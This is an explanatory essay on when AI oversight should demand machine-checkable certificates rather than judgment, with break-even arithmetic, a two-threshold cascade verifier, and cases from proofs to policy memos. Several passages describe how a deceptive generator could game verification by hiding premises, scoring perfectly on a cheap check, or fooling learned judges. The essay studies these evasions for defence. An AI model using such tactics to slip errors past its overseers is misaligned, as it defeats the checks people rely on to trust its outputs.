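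OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. One result disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computer searches must be. The result already had a Lean proof, but OpenAI asked three specialists, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose the hypothesis, to lead the work of verifying and explaining it.

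## When should oversight require a certificate?

An overseer who requires certificates gets fewer false acceptances, but has to do extra checking and loses some good answers. One nearly absolute condition for requiring them is that someone can state exactly what a good output is, because a certificate shows only that an output meets a specification. The other conditions are matters of degree, and the overseer can weigh most of them against each other with simple arithmetic.

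### What favours each approach

Besides an agreed specification, three things strengthen the case for a certificate:

- A false acceptance does much more harm than a refusal.
- The generator has trained against the verifier, or can try again after each rejection. A learned judge's measured error rates then no longer apply, while a fixed checker is no easier to persuade than before.
- Checking takes far less work than producing the answer again. That was true of Necula and Lee's packet filters, but checking the Pythagorean-triples proof took nearly half as much computing time as finding it.

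Holistic judgment is the better choice when people cannot agree on a specification, or when the most likely fault is an omission. It also suits fields where nobody can yet certify most sound answers, and work whose readers need to understand the argument as well as trust it. If errors do little harm and are easy to undo, a certificate may take more effort than it saves.

### When a certificate pays for itself

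Suppose 5 percent of outputs are flawed. In Saldivar and Slivinski's test with planted errors, a judge of whole proofs caught 83.2 percent of the flawed ones, and Theoria's step-by-step judges caught 94.7 percent. At those rates, requiring Theoria's format would prevent

0.05 × (0.947 − 0.832) = 0.00575

missed errors per output, or one in every 174 outputs. If nothing else changed, it would pay when a missed error costs more than about 174 times the extra checking. With 10 cents of extra checking per output, the break-even point is an error that costs about $17.

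This figure is imprecise because the test had only 95 flawed proofs. Sampling error alone could put the gain anywhere from about 5 to 19 percentage points, so the break-even multiple could be between about 110 and 440.

The calculation also leaves out the sound answers that a stricter check refuses. Let *p* be the share of flawed outputs, *g* the gain in detection and *r* the extra share of sound answers refused. If *L* is the cost of a missed error, *C* the extra cost of checking one output and *V* the value of a sound answer, the certificate pays when

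*p* × *g* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *V*

The solver answered 155 of the 185 expert problems correctly. Theoria accepted 38 fewer correct answers than Claude Opus did when Opus could abstain, which makes *r* about 0.245. The table combines this value of *r* with the detection rates from the planted errors. The results are only illustrative because *r* and the detection rates come from different experiments.

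| Outputs that are flawed | Errors prevented per 1,000 outputs | A missed error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 43*C* + 8.5*V* |
| 5% | 5.75 | 174*C* + 41*V* |
| 1% | 1.15 | 870*C* + 211*V* |
| 0.1% | 0.115 | 8,700*C* + 2,130*V* |

Refusals can easily matter more than the cost of checking. If the extra check costs $1 and a sound answer is worth $10, the break-even point at 5 percent rises from $174 to about $580. An overseer who can send refused answers to an expert loses only the expert's fee, so that fee replaces *V*.

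On the expert problems, Theoria avoided five wrong answers but lost those 38 right ones. Even if checking required no resources, this tradeoff would be worthwhile only if one wrong answer did more harm than 7.6 right answers did good.

The case for certificates is weaker when flaws are rare, as the table shows. Deliberate flaws can strengthen or weaken it, because a deceptive generator can choose the type of error. If it always hid a premise, Theoria's advantage would be 28 points instead of 11.5, and the multiple of *C* when 5 percent of outputs are flawed would fall from 174 to 71. If training also raised the share of flawed outputs to half, the multiple would be about 7. But a generator that planted arithmetic errors would remove the advantage, since the two methods caught those equally often. One that deliberately misread the task might escape both methods.

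These figures also assume that Theoria's judges would remain as reliable against a generator trained to fool them. The judges are language models, and Saldivar and Slivinski did not test them against such a generator. A proof assistant would be more robust. If such training cut a learned judge's detection rate to 40 percent while a proof assistant's kernel still rejected every invalid derivation, the multiple at 5 percent would be 33.

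### Paying for the expensive check only when it is needed

An overseer can use different checks for different outputs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a policy that starts with *weak verification*, a fast but unreliable check such as a model's score between 0 and 1. The policy accepts outputs that score above one threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one, and sends the rest to *strong verification*, a slow but trustworthy check such as an expert's inspection.

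To see why two thresholds make sense, suppose a strong check costs $1, accepting a wrong answer costs $20 and rejecting a right one costs $5. If the weak score *w* is the true probability that the answer is right, accepting costs 20 × (1 − *w*) dollars on average and rejecting costs 5*w* dollars. Accepting is cheapest when *w* is above 0.95, rejecting is cheapest when *w* is below 0.2, and the strong check is cheapest in between.

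Kiyani and colleagues prove that a policy of this shape is optimal if the weak score is *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time. The score also has to be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1, because a check that gave every answer the average success rate would be calibrated but couldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

In practice nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, so the algorithm adjusts them as it goes. The user sets two limits: α, the share of wrong answers that the system may accept without a strong check, and β, the share of right answers that it may reject without one. The algorithm also sends a random sample of the outputs it would have accepted or rejected to the strong check, because otherwise it would never learn of its own mistakes. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, the acceptance threshold moves:

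- up by η(1 − α)/*q* if the answer had scored above it
- down by ηα/*q* if not

Here η is a step size and *q* is the probability of a strong check at that score. In the middle band, *q* is 1. The rejection threshold works the same way for right answers.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check is at most

α + (1 + 2η/*q*)/(η*N*) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + log(4/δ)/(3*Nq*)

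where *N* is the number of wrong answers so far and *q* is now the lowest sampling rate. The proof assumes nothing about the questions, the generator or the quality of the weak check.

The extra terms shrink slowly. With α, η and δ all at 0.05 and a sampling rate of one in ten, the guaranteed limit after 10,000 wrong answers is about 15 percent, three times the target. The limit comes within one percentage point of the target only after nearly a million wrong answers. The algorithm did much better in tests, where final error rates were between 4.3 and 5.4 percent with both limits set at 5 percent.

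One test used small Sudoku puzzles, with a check on every move.

| Checking policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With both limits at 1 percent, the system solved nearly as many puzzles with 46 percent fewer strong checks. The saving was smaller on hard competition mathematics, where the system reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent and 2.8 checks when it checked everything. The weak scores separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly on these problems, averaging 0.64 for right answers and 0.26 for wrong ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

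### If the generator learns to score well on the cheap check

The guarantee still holds in a narrow sense, because the proof allows the generator to adapt to every past verdict. Suppose a generator learns to get a perfect weak score for all its wrong answers, with the same settings as before. On average, the system accepts nine wrong answers for each one the random sample catches. That catch raises the acceptance threshold by 0.475, to above 1, so the system accepts nothing automatically. Each further wrong answer lowers the threshold by only 0.0025, so it takes 190 of them to undo the rise. By then the system has accepted nine wrong answers out of 200, or 4.5 percent, which is within the limit.

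While the threshold is above 1, every right answer with a good score also goes to the strong check, so the overseer saves almost no work compared with checking everything.

The guarantee limits the share of wrong answers that are accepted, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong can still rise if the generator gets worse. For example, a 5 percent limit would allow 2.5 accepted errors if the generator produced 50 wrong answers per 1,000, and 25 if it produced 500. The limit is also an average over all rounds, so a generator could concentrate its errors in the cases where they do the most damage. Finally, the guarantee depends on the generator being unable to tell which outputs the system will sample.

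This also depends on the strong check being right. In the experiments, it had access to the correct answers, which overseers of new reasoning do not have. If the strong check is a person reading persuasive prose, a generator might learn to mislead that person too. Where a certificate is available, its checker is a good candidate for the strong check.

### Designs that combine certificates and judgment

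In the simplest mixed design, a program checks the derivation and people read the specification, as mathematicians do with Lean proofs. Two proposals from 2026 would divide the work the same way in ordinary language-model systems and in proof writing.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, certifies the structured steps around a language model, such as weighing a list of claims against sources or deciding whether a command may run, but leaves the model unverified. For an answer based on retrieved documents, one model splits the answer into claims and another estimates whether each document supports or contradicts each claim. A Lean certificate then shows that the answer passed a fixed rule that enough claims are supported and few enough are contradicted. In a test on public question-answering data, this method blocked every planted contradiction, along with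 6.4 percent of the sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6 percent of the sound answers to catch every contradiction.

The certificate guarantees the calculation but not the estimates that go into it. Koomullil lists five assumptions that no proof can remove, including that the split into claims is faithful and that the model judges support correctly. Each needs its own test, repeated whenever the model or the documents change.

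For agents, the system checks written conditions before each command runs. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file commands into agents' work. The certificates blocked 12, a list of forbidden patterns blocked five, and neither blocked any of six legitimate commands that delete or change files. The proofs worked, but the certificates missed six unsafe commands because of flaws in the specification. Five were deletions within the number that the rules allowed, and one was a move for which nobody had written a rule about the file's age.

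Rechecking a certificate takes less than a second. Koomullil estimates, without measurements, that producing one could make an answer cost 5 to 20 times as much as usual. The design is meant for uses where an error costs roughly ten times as much as verification. At that ratio, certificates break even only if they prevent an error in at least one answer out of ten.

In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), a language model writes an outline of a proof in a small formal language. Each step names its method, such as induction or a split into cases. A small kernel turns every step into exact statements to prove. If the outline splits on whether *n* is even, for example, the kernel requires one proof that assumes *n* is even and another that assumes it is not. The kernel proves each statement itself or uses an outside solver, which must supply a certificate. When a step fails,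 the model rewrites only that step.

An accepted proof establishes the formal theorem if the kernel, the certificate checker and the translation into the solver's format are all correct. Kommuru and colleagues single out the translation as a common source of subtle errors. Someone also has to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one. ProofSketcher proved 92.2 percent of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, compared with 88.9 percent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. This compares whole systems, so it does not show that the outlines caused the gain. Another reason for caution about the result is that the logic the paper describes, with equality and simple whole-number arithmetic, is narrower than the mathematics in the benchmark.

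### Four cases

| Case | Is there an agreed specification? | Is checking cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Usually | Yes, once the proof is formal |
| Software change | For safety rules and unchanged behaviour, less often for new features | Often |
| Agent's report of its own work | For actions on record, but not for quality | Yes, if the records are reliable |
| Policy advice | Rarely | Only for parts, such as calculations |

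#### A mathematical proof

Mathematics meets the conditions best, and ordinary researchers can now produce certificates. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

Mathematicians and computer scientists still disagree about what a certificate is worth. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and formal proof directly serves both. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution". They argue that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing it, and that large numbers of unread proofs use up the attention this takes. But a certificate can save attention,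 because readers no longer have to check every inference and can ask whether the result matters. Their objection is a stronger reason for people to read certified proofs as well than to do without certificates.

Someone still has to read the formal statement. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. In Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines, and the best evidence that they are right is that the system proved the theorem from them.

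A certificate for a theorem does not cover the accompanying prose proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve, though many texts are easier. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the formal theorem is true.

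#### A software change

If a change is supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, the old program is the specification and translation validation applies. General rules, such as never reading outside an array, also suit certificates. A new feature is harder to certify because someone has to write down what it should do. In Lorica's (2026) interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discusses why specifications become more important when AI writes the code.

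AI agents can now build much of the checking machinery. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote fast checkers for the answers of automatic solvers and verified the checkers with a tool called Verus. Verus relies on a solver too, so the system also requires a certificate for each of that solver's answers. The certificate shows that a logical query has no solution, but not that the query correctly expresses what Verus was meant to check. The agents therefore also proved that the last part of the translation into queries is correct.

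DeMillo and Lipton opposed formal program verification in a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, for the same reasons they object to unread proofs. The practical part of that objection is weaker when proofs take little effort to produce, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a feature is what users need. A sensible rule would require certificates for safety properties and unchanged behaviour, and have people review the specification and the purpose of everything else.

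#### An agent's report of its own work

When an agent reports that "the tests passed and I sent the file", a program can check both claims against records. Reading the report more carefully would not settle whether they are true. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and requires a proof before each action. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and only then carries out the action.

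In their example, an agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When the agent tries to collect its fee while the visa is pending, the Airlock blocks the payment because no valid proof of completion exists. A limit on each customer's total refunds would work the same way.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold even if the agent is malicious. Their result assumes that the Airlock and its proof checker work, the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate, and the contract matches what the parties meant. They have not yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time or how much useful work gets done. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related method that lets a user check an agent's action against a fixed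 policy without rerunning the agent's work or seeing all its private data.

Some contract terms need judgment, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt, and the model's recorded verdict is final, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a more favorable one. A hotel could still write its description to impress the model. A report can also leave out a problem that no contract term covers. For a long or important task, someone should therefore read the report as a whole, alongside the records and the original request.

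#### Policy advice

Policy advice is the weakest case for requiring a certificate, even though mistakes can be harmful. Suppose a memo recommends closing a bus route because passenger numbers fell by 20 percent. A program can check the percentage and confirm that the quoted figures appear in the source, but it cannot detect that the memo left out the pupils who have no other way to get to school, or determine how much their needs should count against the savings.

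*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language in which a checker tests whether an argument's declared support and objections fit together under a stated policy. An accepted argument can still have false claims, inaccurate evidence, an unsuitable policy or prose that doesn't match the formal version. Writing arguments this way could help anyway, because explicit premises are easier to challenge, and Theoria had its clearest advantage on hidden premises.

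Readers may take a check mark on the structure as approval of the advice. The model verifiers that Yeadon and colleagues tested missed many more errors when told that a wrong answer was correct, and people might also miss more errors after seeing a check mark. An office that uses such certificates could reduce this risk by having someone read the memo and evidence and write down an opinion before seeing the checker's result.
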